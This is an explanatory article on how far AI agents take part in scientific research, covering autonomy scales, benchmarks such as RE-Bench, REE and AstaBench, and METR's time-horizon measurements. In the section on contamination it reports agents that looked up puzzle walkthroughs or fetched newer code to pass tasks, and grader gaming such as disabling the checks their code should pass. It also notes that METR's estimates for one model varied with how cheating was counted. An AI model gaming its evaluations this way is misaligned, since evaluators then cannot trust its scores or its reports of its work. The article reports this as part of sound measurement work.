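# How far AI agents take part in scientific research, and how their part can be measured

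## What does it mean for an AI agent to take part in research?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a code interpreter, a web browser or the software that controls laboratory equipment. Scientists now use agents to write research code, run experiments, prove theorems and draft papers. Some scientists direct every step, while others hand over a topic and get back a manuscript.

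Machines did research before language models existed. In the 2000s, the robot Adam studied yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. King helped build Adam and is therefore not a neutral source, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes Adam the same way.

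Adam worked in one narrow, highly structured area of biology. Language models are less restricted because they can read papers in almost any field and write code for almost any tool. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, took an idea through code, experiments and analysis to a written paper and a simulated peer review. It worked entirely on a computer and only within machine-learning research.

### How an agent works through a task

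A language model on its own only produces text, and it needs software around it, called a scaffold, to act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a scaffold as the system that lets a model act as an agent by handling its inputs, managing its tool calls and returning the results. Many engineers call this a "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that usage of both words has blurred.

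Suppose three researchers want to know whether a new filter for training data makes a small language model more accurate, and they give an agent the question and access to a computer. The agent's model first writes a plan to find the existing training script, add the filter, train the small model with and without it, and compare the results. It then writes a command, which the scaffold runs before adding the output to the model's input. The output might be an error message about a missing column in the dataset, in which case the model revises the plan and writes the next command. This cycle of planning, acting, observing and revising can repeat hundreds of times, until the model returns an answer or runs out of time or money. Some scaffolds also keep notes between steps, or split the work among several copies of a model that plan, code and criticise.

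The loop doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking in its final message, which should be checked by looking for the reservation in the airline's database. Research answers are harder to check because there is often no such record to compare them with.

Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, and not a human, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research. A chatbot that only answers a scientist's questions one at a time falls outside this definition.

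### The phases of research

Research involves many kinds of work, and saying that "agents do research" doesn't specify which of them agents do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown for one field. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is the database that economists use to split American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too vague for this purpose (its first task is to analyse problems involving "computer hardware and software"), so Epoch wrote a list of over sixty tasks in six categories.

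The invented project passes through all six phases. The researchers *decide* to spend three weeks on the filter. They *design* a comparison and *build* the code and datasets. They *run* the training, which includes watching for crashes and keeping the hardware in use. They *analyse* the results and *communicate* them to colleagues. OpenAI has since sorted its own researchers' use of agents by these six phases.

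Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement), and calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that the list describes research as humans do it today. Future systems might skip some tasks, such as writing memos for one another, or make progress in ways the list does not include.

Epoch made the taxonomy for companies at the frontier of AI, where nearly every experiment is a computer program. A taxonomy for chemistry or biology would also need to cover the step between designing an experiment and running it, when someone has to turn the design into a protocol that a particular instrument can execute with the materials in stock. King lists ways this can go wrong, such as software compiling a valid design incorrectly for the instrument, or a robot issuing the right command but failing physically. A wrong command can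 break equipment or injure someone, so it can do far more harm than a wrong sentence in a draft. Analysis is also harder, because a surprising measurement may mean that the theory is wrong or only that the experiment failed.

For mathematics, Epoch's six categories need a separate stage for verification, which may be the stage that matters most when agents take part. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) divides work in information theory into formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it to humans. Its levels of verification run from no complete check, through checks by the authors and by outside experts, to a formal proof that a computer has checked.

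### Autonomy as a question of who decides

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent makes decisions without human direction. It depends at least as much on how people use a system as on the system itself. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes software that scientists can run in three modes, all using the same modules. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists approve or revise both the new objectives and the analysis at every round. In "semi-pilot" mode, they comment only on the analysis, and in "autopilot" mode, they give no input on either.

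Many authors nonetheless try to place systems on a single scale. Takahashi, in *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, borrows the idea from the levels of automated driving, which run from a car that a human drives entirely to one that needs only a destination. Takahashi defines each level by what humans still have to supply.

| Level | Humans supply | The machine does | Example in Takahashi |
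|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program | Calculates | Shell trajectories on ENIAC, 1946 |
| 1 | A search space and a scoring function | Searches inside the computer | Go; many theorem provers |
| 2 | A search range and a scoring function | Searches by running real experiments | A robot that ran 700 photocatalyst experiments in 7 days |
| 3 | The form of the hypotheses, a way to build the first model, a measure of information gained | Generates hypotheses in that form and tests them | A yeast-biology system, 2019 |
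| 4 | The object of study and a measure of information gained | Generates and tests hypotheses of any form | The AI Scientist, within a narrow domain |
| 5 | The research aim | Plans and carries out the research | None |
| 6 | Nothing | Sets its own aim | None |

The driving scale accounts for where the car can drive, but Takahashi's scale deliberately excludes how hard the scientific problem is. A theorem prover that searches from fixed axioms therefore stays at level 1 no matter how deep the theorem is, and a level 6 system could be less able than a human. King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, also separates a system's level from the quality of its work, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

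*Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper on authorship, instead uses four levels: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. To settle credit, it matches each level to a way of acknowledging the AI's contribution, and it argues that no AI system should be an author. Four familiar words suit a journal's submission form better than seven technical levels, but on their own they don't show who decided what, and other publications use them differently. "Collaborator" is the third of the four levels here, below autonomous discoverer. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a "genuine collaborator" is a system at the top of the scale that conducts the whole cycle of discovery with minimal human intervention. In Epoch's ratings, AI that "collaborates" does large chunks of a task under close human direction.

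Numbered scales also differ. Ding and colleagues place The AI Scientist at level 4 on a scale that goes up to 5, because its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, places the same system at level 2 of 4, because humans still have to judge whether its results are valid and new. Takahashi's level 4 depends on a third criterion, the free form of the hypotheses. These authors mostly agree about what the system does but disagree about which decision should determine its level.

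Even one scale is hard to apply consistently. Ding and colleagues had a second person re-rate ten systems, and the two raters agreed on the autonomy level only half the time, compared with 90% of the time on which materials the developers had released. The second rater had read only the abstracts, so the two might have agreed more often on autonomy after a fuller reading. Ding and colleagues treat the levels as coarse labels.

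Autonomy is probably better described in parts. Ding and colleagues ask who selects the problem or the next action, who judges novelty and evidence, whether the system acts without approval at each step, whether it revises hypotheses when results come in, and whether the developers disclose what humans did. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, link levels of autonomy to stages of research. Under either approach, an agent can score high on running experiments and low on choosing them, which seems to fit most current systems better than any single number.

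Full autonomy, the top of the scale, is not always the goal. For large shared facilities, where mistakes have serious consequences and every visiting team brings a different experiment, *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) aims for supervised operation because it considers full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk.

### Capability, participation and acceleration

Capability is what an agent can do when tested. Participation is the share and kind of actual research work that agents do. Acceleration is how much faster research advances than in an earlier reference period, and AI's contribution to it needs a separate estimate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, distinguish these for AI research. They treat test results as a leading indicator of what AI could automate, and propose measuring what it actually automates in other ways,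 such as by tracking how researchers spend their time. They note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and seldom cover the choice of research ideas.

AI agents can become more capable without taking a larger part in research. When a company releases a better model, every test score may go up before any laboratory has changed how it works. Use of the same product can also vary widely between groups. A report covered in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) compared Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the ChatGPT chatbot by output tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens among OpenAI's own employees, 63% at other organisations and 16.5% among individual users. These people do all kinds of work, not only research, and part of the gap must come from what they need done, but a test of the agent would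 not reveal the gap at all.

Participation can also rise without any change in capability, when a price cut or a manager's order leads researchers to use the same model in more projects.

More participation by agents does not necessarily speed up research either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that growing automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. If each advance in a field took twice as many experiments as the last, agents could do most of the work by running all the extra experiments, without advances arriving any more often than before.

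Research can speed up without agents. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, but it is not an agent because it doesn't make plans or choose experiments. Its database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and looking one up may save a biologist a good deal of laboratory work. Faster computers also speed up research. OpenAI reported that its researchers ran more experiments each in 2026, but it added that its computing power had also grown significantly, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

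### One project, six shares

Suppose the three researchers with the data filter finish their project. They worked 360 hours in total, and their paper reports four findings.

| Unit counted | Agents | Researchers | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text written | 20 million | 100,000 | 99.5% |
| Lines of code in the final version | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Hours of running or working | 540 | 360 | 60% |
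| Hours, with agents' work counted at the time a skilled person would need | 360 | 360 | 50% |
| Findings, by who had the idea | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Decisions in the project log | 10 | 190 | 5% |

All six figures are correct, and a press release could quote any of them. But the agents' share of the findings depends on what counts as taking part. They wrote code for all four findings, so their share is 100% if helping counts and zero if only unaided work does. Counting decisions is also flawed, because it gives the choice of a file name the same weight as the choice to discard an awkward result.

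Tian and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion about mathematics. They argue that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning until someone specifies the quantity being measured, because time, length of text, proof steps and originality can give very different answers. A short lemma, for example, may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. Contributions also depend on one another, as when a human simplifies a problem, which makes the AI's lemma possible. Tian and Narayanan recommend that authors instead describe the AI's role at each stage. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) similarly proposes, for science as a whole, extending the contributor lists that many journals already print to include the extent and autonomy of AI involvement at each stage.

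None of the six shares measures the speed-up. Suppose the researchers' 360 hours took them three weeks, and training runs, during which everyone waited, took four more, for a total of seven weeks. Without agents, the researchers would have had to do the other 360 hours of work themselves, and the project would have taken ten weeks. Agents that wrote 90% of the code therefore made the project about 1.4 times as fast. If a third of the agents' work went into side experiments that researchers would not have run themselves, the project would have taken nine weeks without agents, and the speed-up falls to about 1.3 times. Even if agents took over all the remaining human work, the four weeks of training would limit the speed-up to at most 2.5 times.

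### Three terms for reading test results

Most evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Contamination means that a benchmark's answers are in a model's training data or that the model can access them during the test. Answers can end up in training data because test designers often take tasks from public code, competitions and papers, which developers also use to train models. Chan and colleagues note that the score then overstates what the model can do.

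The second kind is specific to agents, because they can look up answers while working on a task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched their institute's logs and found agents that had looked up walkthroughs of security puzzles online or fetched a newer version of the code they were supposed to repair. Successes obtained this way made up at least 0.3% of the logs on one benchmark and at least 0.1% on another. They distinguish this from grader gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance by disabling the checks that its code should pass.

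Held-out tasks are test tasks that the testers keep private so that developers cannot train models on them. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data inside a sealed environment. Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, and it gives little protection if the agent has a web browser and the answer is already public.

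Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, such as by giving it a better scaffold, clearer instructions, more time or several attempts. Chan and colleagues caution that results can depend on the scaffold and the task set-up, which makes scores from different testers hard to compare. If one laboratory lets a model rerun its failed code and another does not, they may report different abilities for the same model. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so even a test free of contamination, which raises scores, can understate what an agent could do if someone spent a month improving its scaffold.

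## How well do agents do when a program can score the result?

In some research, a program can score an agent's work without a human judge, because the goal is to improve a number such as a classifier's accuracy, a program's running time or the length of a delivery route. Agents now do very well on tests of such work. On one that covers 23 scientific domains, the best agent beat an expert's solution on 86 of 100 problems. What that result means depends on how good the expert solutions were, how long the agent had, and how much of the research the test's designers had already done.

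### How such a test works

The designers choose a problem and supply a program that already solves it, though not very well. They choose a metric, such as accuracy, and set a limit on computing time, perhaps 12 hours on one GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computing). The agent edits the program, runs it, checks the metric and edits again. When time runs out, a scorer runs the final version on data the agent has never seen.

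The unseen data matter because the agent gets many tries. Suppose it makes 200 small changes, none of which has any real effect. Each measured accuracy will be slightly off by chance, and the agent will keep the change that scored highest. The apparent gain disappears on fresh data, a problem known as overfitting. Many designers therefore split the data into a validation set, on which the agent can check its score any number of times, and a private test set.

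Nobody can average an accuracy with a running time, so designers convert raw scores to a common scale. The simplest is the normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − start) / (expert − start)

If the starting program has an accuracy of 0.60, the expert's solution 0.80 and the agent's 0.85, the score is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, meaning the agent's improvement was 25% larger than the expert's. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the agent matched the expert. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

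It behaves badly when the expert barely beat the start. With a start of 0.78, the same agent would score 3.5, and a few such problems can dominate an average. It also gives equal credit for easy and hard gains, although going from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a quarter of the remaining errors and going from 0.60 to 0.65 removes only an eighth. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark from September 2026, handles both problems. For metrics with a best possible value, it compares distances from that value on a logarithmic scale:

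u = log(start's distance / agent's distance) / log(start's distance / expert's distance)

If the starting program earns zero, the reward is u / (1 + u). Matching the expert gives 0.5, and the reward can't exceed 1. The agent in the example gets u = 1.42 and a reward of 0.59, so the same work can score 1.25 on one scale and 0.59 on another. Headline scores from different benchmarks can't be compared without knowing the scale each one uses.

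### Agents and people on the same clock

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, most of them at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared agents with human experts under the same conditions. It used seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as speeding up a piece of GPU code and training the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each agent and expert got a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs and a way to score their progress. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the designers' own strong solution.

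With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best result from four experts who each worked for eight hours.

The agents tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most were worthless, but a few were excellent. On the GPU code task, two models each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who attempted the task. People started slowly but made better use of additional hours than the agents did.

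Wijk and colleagues reasoned that agents probably can't automate experts' work if they do much worse than the experts under equal conditions. Good results are weaker evidence that agents can automate it, because the tasks were smaller than real research projects, with clearer goals and faster feedback. An agent could outperform the experts on all seven tasks and still be unable to do their work.

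### REE: 100 problems from 23 domains

*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) applies a similar design beyond machine learning. Its 100 problems come from active research in five broad areas of science, and domain specialists reviewed each one. An agent gets a working starter solution and up to 12 hours to improve it.

REE compares the agent's solution to each problem with an established expert solution, which Xuan evaluated under comparable conditions. Experts don't compete directly with the agent, as they did in RE-Bench. An established solution might be the result of years of work or a standard method that no one had tuned for the dataset, and beating the former would be far more impressive.

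Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, with wins in all five areas. On average, both passed the expert within the first two hours. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) doesn't name REE, but the test it describes has the same number of tasks, time limit and top two scores. It reports 67 wins for GLM-5.3 and 61 for Grok 4.7, the other two agents. Claude won by more than five points on 72 tasks and by five or less on 14.

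EconoTimes also notes that each agent ran only once per task. Claude's lead over Sol is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better. Even if Claude won every problem that Sol won and five more, two equally good agents would produce a split that lopsided about one time in sixteen. Both agents' lead over the expert solutions is much too large to be luck.

### How strong was the human solution?

Agents can beat expert algorithms on some problems and lose to them on others in the same field. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) had agents write optimisation algorithms from scratch. On flow-shop scheduling (finding the best order to send jobs through a row of machines), the agents consistently beat the human algorithms in the comparison and improved on some of the best known bounds. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities),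 they did not match the mature expert algorithm. On a problem scored by percentage of waste, three agents averaged between 18.7% and 27.4%, against 5.3% for the human reference. Someone who tested only scheduling problems would have concluded that agents are better than people at designing algorithms.

*Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) compares agents with methods from published papers. AI agents turned 1,000 AI papers into research tasks by reproducing each paper's method and building a program to score it, and no human reviewed the resulting tasks. The agents could shrink the experiments to save computing power. In one task, a method for training image classifiers runs on a reduced version of the usual image collection. The method was presumably tuned for the full-sized experiment, so it may be easier to beat on the smaller one.

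*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a Berkeley benchmark built from 48 computer-science papers. Its makers deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write code that performs better than the original.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested agents on a problem from a public leaderboard, where people compete to train a small language model to a set error on unseen text in the fewest steps. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect ran 18 models on this problem, 153 times in total, with no internet access. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, a normalised score of (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 0.82. Claude Opus 5 came second with 0.54, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.08. These scores are from each model's best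 run. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after a day.

| Test | Human reference | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|
| REE | An established expert solution | Ahead on 86 of 100 problems |
| Scientist World | The paper's method, rebuilt by agents, sometimes at smaller scale | Frontier agents ahead 74% of the time |
| FrontierCS 2 | The authors' own code | Ahead on 28 of 48 papers |
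| Training-speed runs | The record on a public leaderboard | 82% of the way from baseline to record |

Agents do worse further down the table, where the human reference is probably harder to beat. The tests also differ in field, time limit and models (the training-speed runs used older models than REE), so the table can't show how much of the drop is due to the human reference.

### What more time buys

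In RE-Bench, longer time budgets favoured people over agents, but newer agents keep improving for much longer. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap to the human training-speed record in 24 hours and 82% in 8.7 days, so a one-day test would have missed half of that progress.

Agents can also get stuck and then improve again. *Infrathon* (2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 problems in making AI software run faster. In 51 of the 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its allotted time without improving. Extra time can help less on other tasks. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the system in *Pro² Agent* (2026) won medals in 70.7% of competitions in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48.

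A score at the deadline says nothing about whether the agent reached it in the first hour or the last. Bespoke Labs therefore averages the private test reward over the whole run:

average reward = sum of (reward × hours held) / total hours

AutoResearchExam has 29 machine-learning tasks, and each run lasts 24 hours. After every submission the agent sees its validation score but never its test score. An agent's average reward over a run depends on how early it improves. If its reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after six hours, it averages 0.525, but if the same improvement comes after 18 hours, it averages 0.375. GPT-6 Astra had the better test reward for about the first three hours, then Claude Fable 5.1 moved ahead. Fable's average since the start of the run only passed Astra's by about hour 22, and then narrowly. Someone who needs a result within a few hours might reasonably prefer a different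 model from someone who can wait a day.

The private test score also reveals false progress. On a task to generate text faster on ordinary processors, Fable's test score sometimes fell when its best validation score rose, a sign of overfitting. Bespoke Labs measures the gap between the two scores for every model, but cautions that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting.

Another of its experiments suggests that much of what an agent learns in a long run can be stated very briefly. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier runs into a single sentence and gave it to Claude Opus 5 as a hint at the start of a short run. Opus's average reward on 22 tasks rose from 0.441 to 0.547, about 70% of the gain from a full run without the hint, which reached 0.592. Contamination could therefore raise a score a great deal through one good sentence in the training data, even without a leaked solution.

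### Old methods, carefully applied

On REE, the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined the field's established methods. Prime Intellect likewise saw no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and the changes that helped all resembled published ones.

This is some evidence, though not strong, that agents are better at applying ideas than at coming up with them. People's improvements often recombine known methods too, so a fair comparison would require classifying the human solutions in the same way. The tests also encourage agents to be cautious, because an agent with a working program, a deadline and a score after every attempt has more reason to make safe modifications than to spend ten hours on an idea that will probably fail.

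Agents differ widely in how they search. Bespoke Labs had a language model review 200 rounds of work from each agent and pick out those in which the agent only adjusted the settings of an existing method. These made up 55.5% of the rounds for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.0% for Fable 5.1. Sol makes many more submissions, while Fable sometimes tries several variants privately before submitting one, which probably explains part of the difference.

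In the training-speed runs, almost every model found the same winning ideas, and results differed because some models tested those ideas more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the training recipe had changed. Prime Intellect had told the agents how much results vary by chance, but its estimate was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation itself, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

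*Singularity-Bench* (2026) describes similar habits in tasks that cover the stages of building a language model. Opus 5.5 measured the hardware's speed before choosing the size of its model, started its main pre-training run after 44 minutes, and decided in advance how it would select a final version, a step many human researchers skip. These habits are part of research skill, but a count of new methods would miss them.

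### Without a visible score

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, tests agents without the score that normally guides their work. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), each agent gets an open machine-learning problem, 12 hours and access to powerful GPUs, but can't see the final evaluation criteria. It has to devise its own experiments and metrics and decide how much to trust them. One challenge is to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change a model's weights.

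Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models on FrontierML, with an average normalised score of 0.523, and no model reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 challenges. Agents may well do worse when they have to choose their own metric, but comparing this result with the 86% on REE doesn't establish that, because the FrontierML problems may be harder and 0.523 is a point on a scale, while 86% is a proportion of wins. Running the same problems with and without a visible score would separate the effect of choosing a metric from the effect of harder problems.

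*AstaBench* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers more stages of research. Ai2 also enters its own agents in the benchmark. AstaBench combines 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems, many based on requests from real users. The problems fall into four categories: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying an idea through to a written report. Much of this work has no natural metric, so each problem comes with a rubric, and the scoring program is a language model that applies it.

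AstaBench also reports what each answer costs. An agent can often raise its accuracy by solving a problem many times and taking a majority vote, so a ranking without prices may only show which agent spent the most. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 led with 58.0% at $3.54 per problem, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor by 2.7 points and cost about 62% more.

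On the longest tasks, success on separate steps can be misleading. On the harder set of complete projects in 2025, the best agent often got through 60 to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the projects without a fault. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 70% of the time would likewise get all ten right only about 3% of the time. Opus 4.7 later scored 10.2 points above its predecessor on complete projects, the only one of the four categories in which it beat GPT-5.5. The judge for that category is also a Claude model, as Ai2 points out, so some of Claude's lead, there and overall, may come from the judge.

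### The work done before the agent starts

In most of these tests, someone else has already chosen the research question and the metric and written a working program. If the researchers from the earlier example turned their data filter into such a test, the agent would receive the training script, a goal of higher accuracy and a set of test questions to measure it. The agent would not have to decide whether filtering was worth three weeks of work or whether those test questions were the right ones. A filter that raised average accuracy by deleting all text in rare dialects would count as a success.

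Scientist World removes part of this help. In one mode the agent starts from the paper's method, and in another it gets only the problem. Both modes still fix the question and the metric. The model that was best at improving an existing method was not the best at inventing one, so results from tests that supply a working method may not apply to projects that start without one.

The format also restricts which research can appear. REE's tasks involve no physical experiments or collection of new data. Even within AI, Lu and colleagues had to discard papers whose main contribution was a theory, a dataset, a benchmark or a single finding. Their screens for quality and type reduced 124,816 papers to 21,354. The quality screen kept roughly the top quarter, so the requirement for a number to improve seems to have removed about a third of the remaining papers.

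A high score is still directly useful in research where a program can already score the result, such as making GPU code faster. In other research, even a real gain may not carry over to other settings. Prime Intellect is not sure that the tricks its agents found on a very small language model would work on a large one, so somebody has to judge whether they are worth trying. A fixed metric can't score such judgements, so tests that include them need people or other models to read the work.

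## How long a task can agents finish, and why is that now hard to measure?

Benchmarks use different scales, so METR put tasks on a common scale by timing how long people take to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in spring 2025, had a horizon of about two hours. A year later, METR estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

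The number has been influential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### From timed tasks to one number

METR's current set, introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where there are no reliable times, METR mostly uses experts' estimates.

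An agent then makes six attempts at each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the horizons.)

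Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.7. An 8-hour task is half as long as the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or 67%. For a 32-hour task it is 33%. An 80% chance requires β(log2 h − log2 t) to equal ln 4, about 1.39, so log2(h/t) is 1.98 and t is about 4 hours. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is only 10 minutes, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's authors, estimates in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

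A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up and work in parallel.

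### The trend, and where the estimates stop

Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent growth has been faster. METR's January 2026 estimates put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the speedup comes from a change in the tasks used, as the older set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, with mostly the same models.

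The latest values come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed it on 6 October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon in hours (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 0.8 (0.4–1.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 1.1 (0.5–2.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 1.2 (0.5–2.8) |
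| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 1.5 (0.9–2.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 0.9 (0.4–1.8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon, so which model ranks higher depends on the reliability required. METR reported the Mythos figure as "at least 16 hours" because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

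METR added Mythos Preview to its data file on 8 May 2026, and the file contained nothing newer in October. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three widely different estimates, because the result depended on how METR counted cheating.

Kwa trusts the long-run slope much more than any single estimate, and has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Trusting the slope seems right for the past trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000 and fairly large timing errors would barely change it. Forecasts are much less certain. A reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data equally well. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, they reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the doubling speeds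 up, they could reach that length as early as mid-2028.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only with tasks that the agent often fails. If an agent passes nearly every task, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and the upper end of the confidence interval depends heavily on which curve METR fits.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When Alexander Barry changed all those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain the fit.

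The horizon of Opus 4.6 also fell to about 7 hours when Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total. Most of that drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks that the model did extremely well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Barry calculates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy list are probably too high, which would make the best models' horizons too long. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though Barry can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

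The 80% horizons are also disputed. The reanalysis finds them about ten times too long, because METR's model does not account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Barry's alternative curves gave longer horizons, up to double METR's figures.

The UK AI Security Institute, as quoted in METR (2026), also caps its agents at 2.5 million tokens in one of its tests because they otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures a different quantity, the horizon of a model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which makes the fitted curve less appropriate there too.

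The obvious remedy is to build longer tasks, and METR has said since January 2026 that it is working on them. This takes a lot of labor. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post calling for longer tasks, says that collecting even the incomplete set of human times for METR's existing tasks took several researcher-years. The reply also argues that longer tasks would be less valid, because most work that takes a person 16 hours or more isn't self-contained. Some long tasks are self-contained. In April 2026, early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR worked on, showed agents finishing coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. But rebuilding a program has an unusually clear target, since the original already exists.

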